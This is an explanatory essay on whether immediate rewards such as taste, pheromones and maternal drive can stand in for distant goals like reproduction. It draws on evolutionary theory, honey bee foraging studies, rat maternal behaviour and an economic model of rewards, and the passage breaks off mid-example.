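# Whether strong immediate rewards can safely substitute for distant goals in guiding complex behaviour

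## What does it mean for an immediate reward to stand in for a distant goal?

Much of what animals do serves an end months or years away, but something immediate moves them to do it. A bee can gather pollen without thinking of feeding the colony, and animals can mate without thinking of offspring. Writers since at least the eighteenth century have given much the same explanation, that something makes the act attractive now and acts of that kind have usually led to the end. It is harder to settle how far anyone can rely on this arrangement, and for which kinds of behaviour.

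Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a simple example in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. An animal eats sugary food in autumn and stores the energy as fat, which carries it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't need to know any of this. Apples taste good to it, so it only has to work out how to get more of them off the tree.

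The surviving young are a *distant goal*, a result that comes only after several steps. ("Goal" is used loosely, since the animal may have no idea of the result.) The taste is an *immediate reward* because it makes eating attractive at the time, whatever eating leads to later. Hunger is a *drive*, a motivational state that makes certain acts rewarding now. Sweetness is also a *proxy*, something an animal pursues because it has usually gone together with the result that matters, here usable energy. *Planning* means choosing an act because one represents the later result it will help bring about. An animal that shakes a branch to bring down an apple may well be planning for the apple but not for the winter, so we have to ask how far ahead an animal plans as well as whether it plans.

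"Tastes good" is shorthand, because philosophers disagree about what it means to want something. According to the most widely held theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), wanting an apple means being disposed to do whatever one believes will get one. Other theories tie wanting to pleasure, or to a kind of unconscious learning driven by rewards. Some evidence suggests that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are separable, since rats without a working dopamine reward system can apparently still enjoy a taste. The definition of immediate reward above doesn't depend on which theory is right, because it requires only that something attract the animal to the act at the time.

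### Proximate and ultimate explanation

An animal eats an apple because hunger and the taste of sugar move it to eat, and also because natural selection favoured ancestors with that sort of hunger and taste. The biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) gave this distinction its standard form when he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The days had shortened past a certain point. A cold air mass with northerly winds came through that day.

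Mayr called the shortening days and the cold front, which acted on the bird's physiology, the *proximate* causes. The *ultimate* causes were the winter food shortage and the bird's inherited constitution, shaped by thousands of generations of natural selection. A proximate explanation covers what makes the animal act now, and an ultimate explanation covers why selection favoured animals that respond that way. Selection favours organisms with higher *fitness*, which is their success in leaving descendants or copies of their genes.

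The two explanations don't compete, though people have often argued as if they did. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who noted that earlier writers had explained the tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and countered that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes it grow legs. But the thyroid explains how the legs grow, while life on land explains why frogs have them. Someone who concludes that an animal eats "in order to" have young, because eating leads to young, makes the same mistake in the other direction. Mayr himself was willing to call a migrating bird purposeful because it carries an inherited program, so in his usage an animal can act with a purpose without having a plan.

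Two years later Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), split the subject into four problems. Biologists usually count causation (what sets the behaviour off) and ontogeny (how it develops within one life) as proximate, and survival value and evolutionary history as ultimate. According to Taborsky (2014), these questions have guided behavioural biologists for five decades, partly because of a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's article. Ontogeny deserves its separate place because an animal might be born liking sweetness and still have to learn which trees bear apples.

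*Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) argues that Mayr's division suits bird migration, because migrating does not change the seasons, but suits many other cases badly. Its clearest example is the peacock's tail. The peahen's preference is a proximate cause of her choice of mate, but it is also the source of selection on the male's tail, and tail and preference evolve together. Human diets involve a similar loop, since by planting crops and processing food, people created selection for genes that help digest starch. Laland and colleagues conclude that Mayr's scheme may now hamper biology. Their objection applies where the things animals want now change the conditions under which their descendants will live, so it does not affect the apple case, because no animal's taste for sugar alters the length of the winter.

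### Smith and James

The argument that immediate rewards can stand in for distant goals is older than the theory of evolution. Adam Smith reached it in *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759) while discussing punishment. People want society to survive, he wrote, but they approve of punishing wrongdoers directly, without first reasoning that punishment preserves society. He thought the same held for the two great ends of animal life, self-preservation and the propagation of the species. Human reason is too "slow and uncertain" to find the means to these ends, so hunger, thirst, sexual passion, the love of pleasure and the dread of pain make us pursue the means for their own sakes.

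Smith says that we love life, dread death and want the species to continue, but that we have no dependable way of working out which acts serve these distant goals. Instinct prompts us to the right acts instead. He expected instinct to do this well because he believed "the great director of nature" had arranged it. Without that director, the fit between our appetites and those goals needs another explanation and is not guaranteed to hold everywhere.

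In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James complained that people name instincts after their usefulness, as with "self-preservation" or "maternity", and then imagine the animal obeying an abstract idea it could never have formed. A cat chases a mouse because a running mouse triggers the chase. James thought the same was true of people eating, and wrote that "not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility." The diner eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more. James supposed that a broody hen finds a nestful of eggs fascinating and precious, so she puts up with the tedium of sitting on it without needing any idea of chicks.

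James's evidence was thin by later standards. He relied on naturalists' descriptions, many from the German writer G. H. Schneider, and on how eating and loving feel to people. He admitted that we can interpret the instincts of animals only through our own.

James thought that animals can learn what their actions lead to. An insect that never sees her eggs hatch must always lay them blindly, but a hen that has already raised a brood probably expects something when she sits on her second nest. A rat that once escaped a trap remembers it, and the memory works against the pull of the bait. But James denied that reason can hold back an impulse by itself. He thought only another impulse can do that, though an inference may stir the imagination and so release one. If he was right, even an animal with a lot of foresight acts on that foresight only when the foreseen result attracts or repels it now.

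### Rewards close to behaviour and far from reproduction

Yudkowsky's version replaces Smith's director with natural selection and explains why certain things came to be rewarding. In his terms, a reward signal such as sweetness has a short-distance correlation with behaviour and a long-distance correlation with reproduction. An animal tastes sweetness within a second or so of biting, and can use it to compare one tree with another. Reproduction is close to useless as a signal for learning what to eat, because the animal finds out only once, months later, whether it has young, after thousands of other acts that might equally have made the difference.

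How much the animal works out for itself varies. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a fixed rule, such as mating with anything that has a red dot on its back, with a drive such as hunger. Hunger can lead us to open a fridge and eat a slice of cheese, though we inherited no specific behaviour for doing so and each had to work it out. Because a drive leaves the means open, it is far more adaptable than a fixed rule, but the animal also has more ways to satisfy it without achieving the result it evolved to promote.

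Yudkowsky argues that our ancestors had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about consequences across many domains. When they began to, they reasoned about how to get what they already found rewarding. Selection did not replace these rewards with an explicit aim of reproducing, because selection works by small changes and that would have meant rebuilding the whole system at once. Such an aim would also have required knowledge that nobody had. Biologists formed the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies of one's genes passed on through relatives as well as through one's own young, only in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky's account is an argument rather than a finding, and formal models are needed to show when selection would reward the steps toward reproduction.

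The slogan for this view comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for ancestors. An organism executes it in the sense that the trait keeps operating as built, whether or not it still has that effect. Their reason, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and adjust its behaviour to suit. It can only change which traits are common in later generations.

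Yudkowsky explains the slogan in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* using the example of taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. In rich countries calories are now abundant enough to do harm, and ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors ate. The liking hasn't changed, just as a Phillips screwdriver doesn't reshape itself when someone holds it against a flat-head screw. According to the wiki entry, if taste buds tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which mostly doesn't happen.

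An organism can both execute instructions and search for the best option, just as a chess computer follows its program and picks the move with the highest score. A hungry person, for example, may search cleverly for the best meal in town. The slogan means only that the search does not maximize fitness itself.

### Three separate claims

People who find this persuasive often conflate three claims. The first is that animals do act on immediate rewards. James's cases support this, and hardly anyone disputes it as a broad description, though it leaves open whether some animals sometimes act on more than immediate rewards.

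The second claim is that acting on immediate rewards works well. The ultimate explanation gives this some support, but less than it may seem. If a taste for sugar spread by selection, it helped ancestors reproduce, on average, in the conditions they lived in. It may still have harmed a great many of them, and its past success doesn't show that it would help in conditions they never met.

The third claim is that an agent able to plan could do without distant goals, because pursuing strong enough immediate rewards would lead it to the same results. Neither of the other two claims establishes this. Smith defends instinct on the grounds that reason is weak, so his argument loses force as the reasoner improves. Yudkowsky argues for nearly the reverse of the third claim, that a pure planner that cared only about reproduction could in principle do without the drives. He says it would not need hunger,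 because it would eat if it knew that it would otherwise starve. Humans are planners who mostly want the old rewards, and they invented contraception, which lets them have the reward of sex without reproducing.

### Three tests of "safely"

Whether contraception counts as a failure depends on the result one has in mind. Measured against reproduction it is one. Measured against what most people want from their lives it is nothing of the kind, and Yudkowsky himself is glad that humans are not fitness-maximizers. So "safe" means little until somebody names the result that the reward is supposed to serve. With that done, three questions can be put to any immediate reward:

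1. Does every needed step get done?
2. Does the reward still go with the result when conditions change?
3. Does the pursuit stop once it no longer serves the result?

James's chapter includes the example of a hamster storing corn, which Schneider broke down into three impulses. The sight of a full ear makes the hamster strip it, full cheek-pouches make it hurry home, and the sight of the store makes it empty them. The hamster completes every necessary step because each one brings it to whatever triggers the next. If storing corn also required a step that nothing triggered, or one that hurt and brought no immediate reward, there would be no reason to expect the hamster to take it.

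A fish's appetite for worms can stop serving its survival when conditions change. James observed that more worms are off hooks than on them, and concluded that a fish does best to bite at every worm. But that also depends on how much harm a hook does. Suppose a free worm brings the fish a benefit *b*, a hooked one does it harm *c*, and a share *h* of worms have hooks. Biting pays off on average only if (1 − *h*)*b* is greater than *hc*. If the harm of being caught is a thousand times the benefit of a worm, the rule fails once more than about one worm in a thousand has a hook, even though the worms look as good as ever. A young goose runs a similar risk if the first moving object it can follow after hatching isn't a goose, because, as Mayr describes, it accepts that object as its parent.

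Animals may not stop a behaviour when it no longer serves its goal. Broody hens, for example, will sit where there are no eggs. Ducks stop laying when they see enough eggs in the nest, so if someone keeps taking the eggs away, they go on laying, even after they have laid perhaps twice as many as they usually sit on. The sight of the eggs is only a proxy for having laid enough, and it fails once a farmer starts collecting them.

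## How do immediate drives get a hive stocked and young raised?

James's hamster gathers and stores its corn alone, but in a honey bee colony no single worker takes pollen all the way from the flower to the larva that needs it. A mother rat is present at every stage from mating to weaning, but different things drive her at different stages. Both processes end in surviving young, and at each step we can ask what drives the animal and what makes the next step happen.

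### From the flower to the larva

Pollen is the only source of protein for honey bees. *Regulation of pollen foraging in honeybee colonies* (Dreller, Page and Fondrk, 1999) describes how it reaches the larvae. A forager returns with pollen packed onto her hind legs and finds a comb that contains young larvae. She looks into several cells, presumably for one with room in it, then backs in and removes the loads. She doesn't feed the larvae, and she hardly eats pollen herself.

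Nurse bees eat the stored pollen, their glands turn its protein into a liquid food, and they feed this to the larvae. Foragers unload pollen close to the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae), where the nurses already work, so the nurses can find it without any direct exchange with the foragers.

Nurses and foragers are mostly the same bees at different ages. Lars Chittka, who studies bee behaviour, writes in Natural History (2022) that workers clean cells in their first few days, tend the brood or the queen from about day 3 to day 20, and start to forage at around two or three weeks old. Workers are sterile, so they pass on copies of their genes only through relatives, and most of the larvae they raise are sisters or half-sisters.

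A forager that used to be a nurse might have some idea of what her work leads to, like James's hen on her second nest. But she can hardly have learned to forage from the results, because she may well die before a larva that ate her pollen can fly. A worker takes about 21 days to develop from egg to adult and then typically lives only for weeks.

### How pollen foraging follows need

A colony keeps only a small reserve of pollen. Dreller and colleagues put it at about 1 kg at any time, while a hive uses some 75 kg over a year, so at the average rate the reserve would last about five days. *Supplementing honey bee (Hymenoptera: Apidae) colonies with pollen increases their pollinating activity* (2023) cites an estimate of about ten days. The colony therefore depends on collection keeping pace with consumption, and it does so quite closely. Colonies that experimenters left short of pollen collected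 it 54% faster than colonies with plenty. Within 16 days, both groups had returned to about their original stores.

In that experiment, about 80% of the difference came from individual pollen foragers being more active and carrying different-sized loads, and only about 20% from a change in how many foragers collected pollen. The 2023 paper instead attributes most of the difference to extra pollen foragers. Either way, bees collect more pollen when it runs low and less when there is plenty.

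Stored pollen causes a colony to collect less pollen, while larvae in open cells, which still need feeding, cause it to collect more. Biologists have disagreed about how foragers come to respond to the stores and the larvae.

Scott Camazine proposed in 1993 that a colony's pollen stores and larvae influence foragers through their food, so foragers needn't encounter either directly. In his account, when a colony has a lot of pollen and few larvae, the nurses make more protein than the larvae can take. They feed the surplus to the foragers, which makes them less inclined to collect pollen. When pollen is short or larvae are many, the nurses have no surplus to give, and the foragers are no longer inhibited.

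He tested the idea in two small observation hives by confining foragers to the bottom comb. Some were behind a single screen, through which bees could still feed one another, and others were behind a double screen, which kept the bees too far apart to do so. The foragers behind the single screen collected less pollen, as the idea predicts.

Dreller and colleagues repeated the comparison in 20 full-sized colonies. They put the screens in at night, when foragers gather near the entrance and nurses stay with the brood, and counted the bees returning the next morning. Colonies with a single screen averaged 47.5 returning pollen foragers, and those with a double screen averaged 40.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what Camazine's explanation predicts.

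Next they placed a comb of pollen where the foragers could reach it but nearly all the nurses couldn't. These colonies averaged 42 pollen foragers, against 73 in colonies that had an empty comb under foil instead, and more of their bees went out for nectar. Colonies with more open brood sent out more pollen foragers, averaging 275 against 191 in colonies with less. But when a screen kept foragers away from the brood, the averages were 166 and 143, which was not a clear difference. Placing an empty comb beside the brood, where foragers unload, raised the number of pollen foragers from 223 to 278 overnight, while placing one at the outer end of the hive had no clear effect.

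These results fit a forager that responds directly to what she meets near where she unloads. The screens weren't perfect. In a trial run, 8 of 428 marked nurses turned up on the foragers' side, and Dreller and colleagues concede that a few nurses could have eaten the added pollen and fed the foragers. They think this unlikely, because nurses and other adult bees feed each other only about once an hour. *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior in Honey Bees* (2019) still gives protein from nurses as the way stored pollen holds foragers back. The effect of stored pollen is much better established than its mechanism.

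The evidence on brood is firmer, because the stimulus can be separated from the larvae. In *Brood pheromone stimulates pollen foraging in honey bees (Apis mellifera)*, Pankiw, Page and Fondrk (1998) used hexane, a solvent, to extract the chemical signal that larvae give off. Colonies with the extract of 1,000 larvae, but no larvae, had about as many pollen foragers as colonies with 1,000 larvae. Colonies with neither had significantly fewer. Adding the extract of 2,000 larvae to colonies that already had 1,000 larvae increased the number of pollen foragers more than 2.5-fold. Foragers responded within an hour.

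Pankiw (2004), in *Brood Pheromone Regulates Foraging Activity of Honey Bees (Hymenoptera: Apidae)*, found similar results outdoors in twelve commercial colonies pollinating cucumbers and courgettes in Texas. An hour after treatment, the six colonies with added pheromone had a higher ratio of pollen foragers to other foragers, and their bees carried heavier loads.

In the colonies that had extract but no brood, bees were collecting food for larvae that didn't exist. The pheromone is a proxy for larvae that need feeding, and it works in an ordinary hive because only brood gives it off in such quantity. But more of it isn't always better for the colony. *Division of labor associated with brood rearing in the honey bee* (Sagili, Pankiw and Metz, 2011) compared different doses and found that colonies on the low dose had the largest foraging force and grew the most, and their bees began foraging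 youngest.

Pollen foraging and brood rearing can also reinforce each other. In the summer experiment in *E-B-ocimene and brood cannibalism* (2025), poorly fed colonies that were given pollen reared more brood and gave off more ocimene, another larval pheromone. More larvae can in turn prompt foragers to collect more pollen, and they also eat the stored pollen that would otherwise slow foraging.

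The hive also needs a suitable number of bees to respond, since it would be wasteful for every bee to rush out at the first sign of shortage. The naturalist François Huber suggested a solution early in the nineteenth century, after watching bees fan their wings to ventilate a hive. According to Chittka, Huber supposed that some bees tolerate bad air less well than others. The most sensitive start fanning first, and if the air gets worse, more bees reach their limit and join in. A suitable number end up fanning without any bee working out how many are needed.

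Foragers differ in a similar way. According to Chittka's article in Natural History, the entomologist Robert Page found that bees already differ in their sensitivity to sugar a few hours after emerging as adults, and that this helps determine whether they later collect pollen or nectar. Pankiw and Page (2001), in *Brood pheromone modulates honeybee (Apis mellifera L.) sucrose response thresholds*, found that brood pheromone makes bees respond to weaker sugar solutions, a trait associated with pollen foraging. They suggest that the pheromone acts quickly on older bees and more slowly on young ones, influencing how the young bees develop as foragers. If so, today's larvae affect which bees collect pollen a few weeks later, without any bee planning for it.

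### Breeding bees to hoard pollen

If a colony's pollen store depends on how readily its workers respond to such stimuli, breeders should be able to change it by selection. Page and Fondrk (1995) did this in *The effects of colony-level selection*. They measured the area of stored pollen in 127 commercial colonies in Californian almond orchards, where the average was 1,210 square centimetres. They then chose ten colonies with large stores, averaging 2,051 square centimetres, and ten with small stores, averaging 647, and bred a high-pollen and a low-pollen strain from them. In each generation, they used the most extreme daughter colonies as parents of the next.

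After one generation of selection, the high strain stored 2.3 times as much pollen as the low strain, and by the third generation it stored six times as much. Both strains had the same total number of foragers, but selection had changed what they collected. In the third generation, the high strain had 37% more pollen foragers than the low strain and 16% fewer other foragers.

Page and Fondrk started the third-generation colonies by putting each selected queen in with ordinary workers. For the first month, the queens and brood belonged to the two strains but the foragers did not, and at the end of that month the colonies' stores didn't differ significantly. The stores diverged once the queens' own daughters had grown up. The difference therefore probably came from how the workers responded, not from a stronger stimulus given off by the queen or the brood.

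Although the high-strain colonies stored more pollen, they had significantly less brood than the low-strain ones by the last measurement. Bees store pollen in the middle of the nest, around the brood, so in a hive of fixed size the growing store took up space where the queen would have laid eggs. Page and Fondrk report, from unpublished data, that both strains had equal amounts of brood in the next generation, which was kept in hives with twice the volume. They think wild nests are closer in size to the smaller hives.

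A stronger drive to collect pollen helps the brood only while pollen is the limit on its growth. Once space is the limit, more stored pollen leaves fewer cells for larvae. Page and Fondrk selected colonies for how much pollen they stored, regardless of how many young they raised. Natural selection would work against colonies that crowded out their own brood, so we would expect it to favour a drive well short of the strongest possible.

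### Does pollen reward the bee that gathers it?

The immediate reward of nectar is easy to explain because foragers drink it and it tastes of sugar. Pollen is harder because they carry it home without eating it. Something must attract them to pollen, but that doesn't show whether touching it is rewarding in the stronger sense that a bee will learn to associate other cues with it.

Researchers use a reflex to test whether pollen is a reward for honeybees. A hungry bee extends her proboscis, the tube she drinks through, when sugar water touches her antennae. If an odour comes just before the sugar a few times, she starts to extend it to the odour alone. In *Does pollen function as a reward for honeybees in associative learning?*, Grüter, Arenas and Farina (2008) replaced the sugar with pollen. Many bees, including some that had never foraged, extended the proboscis when pollen touched their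 antennae, and they readily learned an odour that came with it.

Five years later, Nicholls and Hempel de Ibarra (2013), in *Pollen Elicits Proboscis Extension but Does not Reinforce PER Learning in Honeybees*, objected that the earlier experiments lacked a necessary control. Repeatedly touching a bee's antennae might make her more responsive to everything, including odours, without teaching her that one thing predicts another. They gave three groups of about 30 bees the same odour six times. One group then felt a sponge coated with pollen, another felt a clean sponge, and the third got sugar water. In a final test with the odour alone, the sugar group had clearly learned it. The pollen group did no better than the clean-sponge group, even though pollen still triggered the reflex in 60 to 70% of them. Pollen mixed with water didn't teach them the odour either.

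*Pollen reinforces learning in honey bee pollen foragers but not in nectar foragers* (Nery, Moreno Coellar and Arenas, 2020) may reconcile these results. The researchers separated the two kinds of forager and found that pollen helped only the pollen foragers to learn. They proposed that these bees learn from touching pollen with their antennae or feet, without swallowing any. Nicholls and Hempel de Ibarra had caught bees leaving the hive and, before training, didn't sort them by what they collected. They used only bees that responded to pollen as well as sugar, but if many of those were nectar foragers, averaging the results could have hidden a real effect in the pollen foragers.

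The effect of pollen may change within a single trip. *Changes in resource perception throughout the foraging visit contribute to task specialization* (2023) compared pollen foragers arriving at a pollen feeder with those about to leave it. Both groups learned an odour equally well when it came with pollen and sugar together, but the arriving bees learned less well than the departing ones when it came with sugar alone and the pollen came separately. Pollen seems to matter more to bees that have come to collect it than to those that already have their load.

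Free-flying bees provide a more natural test, and most of that work uses bumblebees. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees learn 2 things at once*, a researcher describes an experiment with blue and yellow artificial flowers, in which one colour held only nectar and the other only pollen. Each bee flew between the flowers and the nest, where she removed her pollen and regurgitated her nectar. After a few trips, the bees seemed to know which colour to visit for which food. *Bees associate colour cues with differences in pollen rewards* found that inexperienced bumblebees also learn to associate colours with better or worse pollen. It suggests that any reward pathway for pollen in the bee's brain may be separate from the one for sugar and work in fewer situations.

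Pollen very probably rewards bees that are out collecting it, and perhaps no others. That would suit the task well, because a liking for pollen loads is no use to a worker once the colony needs something else. But a forager that never digests the pollen can't judge its quality by how well it nourishes her. The nurses eat it, so they are better placed to judge. *Young honeybees show learned preferences after experiencing adulterated pollen* tested whether caged bees of nursing age would prefer a different pollen after being given pollen spiked with bitter or toxic substances, and its title reports that they did.

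### Honey for the winter

A pollen reserve gets a colony through a spell of bad weather or a few weeks without flowers. During a shortage from mid-June to late July, the colonies in *Honey bees preferentially consume freshly-stored pollen* ate almost all the pollen they had collected in early summer. Pollen keeps poorly, and the same paper links long storage to slower growth and higher mortality in the bees that eat it, especially if workers don't maintain the cells well.

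Honey is a larger and longer-lasting store than pollen. Dreller and colleagues put a colony's nectar stores at up to 25 kg, which provide the energy that carries it through the winter. Yet bees seem to manage their honey less carefully than their pollen. Clarence Collison, in Bee Culture, describes a 1996 experiment in which Fewell and Winston varied the honey stores of colonies. When honey was short, foragers made no more trips and carried no larger loads, and the colonies brought in no more nectar.

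According to the 2023 paper on pollen supplements, nectar foraging continues as long as there is empty comb to fill. Foragers also respond to how long they wait for another bee to take their nectar. That wait depends on how fast the colony is processing nectar, and a forager can notice it without inspecting the honey.

With a rule like this, a surplus builds up whenever flowers are plentiful, and no bee has to estimate how long winter will last. A worker who collects nectar in June will normally be dead by December, so she gains nothing from the store. Animals that hide food and come back to eat it are a harder case, because they might be foreseeing their own hunger.

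### Mating without a plan for young

A drone, the male honey bee, never meets his offspring, so he cannot learn from having them. Chittka describes hundreds of drones waiting at a mating site for a queen to fly past. Each one that mates dies shortly afterwards, because ejaculation ruptures his genitals. Whatever makes him chase the queen has to work before he has any young.

The queen mates with about twelve drones on average, over one to five flights, and begins to lay soon after she returns. She lives for years and can lay up to 2,000 eggs a day. Because she stores the sperm in her body, she can keep laying long after the mating flights without mating again.

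Male mammals usually survive mating, but offspring still can't serve as an immediate reward for it. Conception happens inside the female after mating, where neither partner can perceive it, and birth follows weeks or months later. Most matings may not lead to a birth. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate by Einon (1998) that a random human sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of producing a successful birth, and adds that the chance varies with the partner's health, age and other features.

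If each sexual encounter has an independent 2% chance of leading to a birth, which is a rough assumption, the chance of no birth after *n* encounters is 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls to about one half after 34 encounters. Someone who found sex rewarding only when it led to a child would go unrewarded 49 times out of 50 on average, and would wait nine months for the reward the other time. People evidently find sex rewarding for other reasons, since they still want it when they use contraception.

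A female rat can want to mate when she already has young to look after. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* (2023) reviews work on the period just after birth, when almost all female rats come into heat again. They are usually sexually active between 6 and 18 hours after delivery, while they are also strongly motivated to care for the new litter. In a large semi-natural enclosure, these females alternated between staying with the pups and mating elsewhere. This shows that the sexual and maternal drives are separate and can motivate a female to do different things on the same day. It doesn't rule out foresight, because a planner intent on a second litter might behave in the same way.

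A pregnant female needs to plan very little. The embryos implant and grow without any decision on her part, and her body supplies them through the placenta. She has to eat and avoid predators, but hunger and fear made her do that before she was pregnant.

### A new drive at birth

Newborn rats need warmth, milk and protection immediately. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* notes that providing care uses up the mother's energy and competes with feeding, rest and her own safety, so pups have to be strongly rewarding for her to keep caring for them. It describes experiments in which female rats pressed a lever for access to pups, at a rate that could exceed the rate for cocaine in the same set-up.

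In the other main test, a rat spends time with pups in one chamber and with something else in another, and researchers then see which chamber she prefers when both are empty. In the first week after birth, according to the review of the postpartum period, mothers come to prefer a chamber they associate with pups, but not one they associate with food. They even prefer a pup chamber to a cocaine chamber. These results show that pups are a strong immediate reward for mothers, though they don't establish that every mother would prefer pups to cocaine at every dose or age of litter. The review puts the peak of maternal motivation in that first week.

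*The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior* describes experiments in which mother rats failed to form a preference for places they associated with pups when a local anaesthetic temporarily silenced the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system. Silencing the medial preoptic area, which connects to the ventral tegmental area and is important for parental care, had the same effect. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring* (Pereira and Morrell, 2020) identifies another region, in the frontal cortex, that biases the choice towards pups when cocaine is the alternative.

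Pups normally have little reward value for rats and mice that aren't nursing, according to the review of prolactin and related hormones. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* adds that pups' distress calls can even repel virgin females. This is a better reason than the timing of heat to doubt that rats mate in order to have pups, because even a virgin rat that could foresee a litter wouldn't yet much want one.

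Virgin female mice can also care for pups, though less readily than mothers. *Wired for motherhood* compared mothers with virgins that had lived alongside a mother and her litter, and with virgins that had repeated contact with pups. All three groups cared for pups, but the mothers picked up a pup almost as soon as they had sniffed it, while the virgins hesitated on the first day of testing. The paper also cites an older experiment in which nursing mice pressed a lever for pups at a much higher rate than virgins did, and suggests that hormonal events during pregnancy and nursing may produce the stronger motivation. If so, pregnancy helps prepare the mother's drive to care for her young, so the drive is strong when they need care.

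### How much of the route one drive covers

A forager's response to brood pheromone gets pollen into a cell near the larvae, and nurse bees then use it to feed them. Sexual desire gets sperm to an egg, but the placenta sustains the embryo, and the mother's attraction to her newborn leads her to care for it. Each drive can be this limited because something else takes over where it stops. The strength of the first drive therefore doesn't fully explain a well-fed larva or a weaned rat.

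Strengthening one drive therefore does little for the other steps. Suppose that raising young takes five steps, each of which independently succeeds 90% of the time. All five succeed about 59% of the time. Making the first step certain raises this only to about 66%, and can lower it if too much of that step interferes with another, as in the hives full of pollen.

The more important questions are whether anything moves an animal to take the next step, and what happens if the usual animal is missing. In bees, foragers can replace missing nurses to some extent. Dreller and colleagues couldn't put brood in with the foragers during their screen experiments, because foragers go back to nursing when they have larvae and no nurses near them. Virgin mice can also come to care for pups they live with, though more hesitantly than mothers. In both cases the young prompt the care they need. A step that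 produces nothing an animal can see, smell or feel at the time has no such prompt, and a stronger drive for the previous step will not supply one.

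## Why would natural selection reward the steps and not only the result?

People enjoy food and sex for their own sake, though natural selection might instead have produced animals that want descendants and eat, mate and nurse only to get them. Yudkowsky explained this by arguing that an explicit aim of reproducing would have required knowledge nobody had. A few economists have made a similar argument with mathematical models, which show when rewarding a step helps and how large the reward should be.

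### A model of a single choice

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal can accept or reject one option, such as a chance to eat something. "Success" might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The animal succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, because a rival may be guarding the food or a drought may make it dangerous to go without. If they never varied, selection could simply make the better act attractive.

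The animal sees only noisy signals of *p* and *q*, called *s_p* and *s_q*. It turns each signal into an estimated chance of success using a rule, φ, under which a higher signal always gives a higher estimate. The crucial assumption is that it must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is reliable and the other worthless.

Economists represent how much an agent wants something by a number called its utility. Here success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Accepting the option brings an extra utility *y*, whatever happens afterwards, so *y* is the immediate reward. If *y* is 0, the animal eats only because it expects eating to help it succeed. It accepts when

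*y* + φ(*s_p*) > φ(*s_q*).

Let δ be φ(*s_p*) − φ(*s_q*), the animal's estimate of how much accepting improves its chances, and let Δ be *p* − *q*, the true improvement. The animal accepts when δ > −*y*, but it would do best to accept whenever Δ > 0. Animals inherit different values of *y*, and animals whose values lead to more success leave more young.

The single rule represents a limit on what animals can inherit. Selection can easily adjust how much an animal likes carrots, even if carrots have complicated effects, because animals with slightly different tastes will raise different numbers of young. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. One life is also too short to learn such things, or to discover that famine can follow generations of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they think any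 real animal's rules must be crude compared with the variety of situations it meets.

### When a reward for the act helps

Their main result, Proposition 1, assumes that the true improvement, on average, never falls as the animal's estimate of it rises. The best reward is then the value of *y* for which

E(Δ | δ = −*y*) = 0.

The left-hand side is the average true improvement on occasions when the animal's estimate is exactly −*y*. On those occasions the reward exactly makes up for the loss the animal expects, so it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If accepting would improve its chances on average, a slightly larger reward would lead it to accept, and it would do better. If accepting would lower them, a slightly smaller reward would be better. When the average is zero, neither change helps.

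Giving no reward for the steps is therefore best exactly when E(Δ | δ = 0) = 0. An animal that reads its signals correctly meets this condition, because options it thinks are equally good are equally good on average. It does best by caring only about the result. It will still make mistakes, but only better information could prevent them.

An animal that misreads its signals can also meet the condition, but only if its errors happen to cancel at the point of indifference. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore say that a reward for the act "generically" helps such an animal, meaning in all but exceptional cases. The reward can also be negative, which makes it an aversion.

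The best reward for an act supplies only the part of the act's value that the animal fails to take into account, not its whole value. Courtship is essential to many animals, but an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship for its own sake.

The best reward also doesn't correct the animal's average error, and can push it further towards an act it already overrates. Suppose that when the animal estimates that accepting would improve its chances by *t*, the true improvement averages 0.1 + 0.5*t*. If its estimates are usually around 0.6, the true improvement is usually around 0.4. This overrating does no harm, because the animal is right to accept on those occasions anyway. But when it thinks accepting would reduce its chances by 0.1, accepting would in fact improve them by 0.05, so it is wrong to refuse. The best reward is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2,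 which is enough to make it accept.

If an act is usually beneficial and the animal's estimates are almost uninformative about it, the best reward for it is very large. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can stop themselves blinking for a few seconds, but the urge soon overrides them, and they hardly ever have good evidence that they would be better off not blinking.

### What the reward is worth in one example

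In one of their examples, the animal sees exactly how good the option is but knows nothing useful about the alternative. The option's chance, *p*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The alternative's chance, *q*, is always 1/3, but the signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. The animal takes both signals at face value.

Without a reward, it accepts whenever *p* is higher than the signal about *q*, which is a random number. It often rejects a good option because the signal happens to be high. For instance, if *p* is 0.5 and the signal is 0.7, it refuses, although accepting would have raised its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2.

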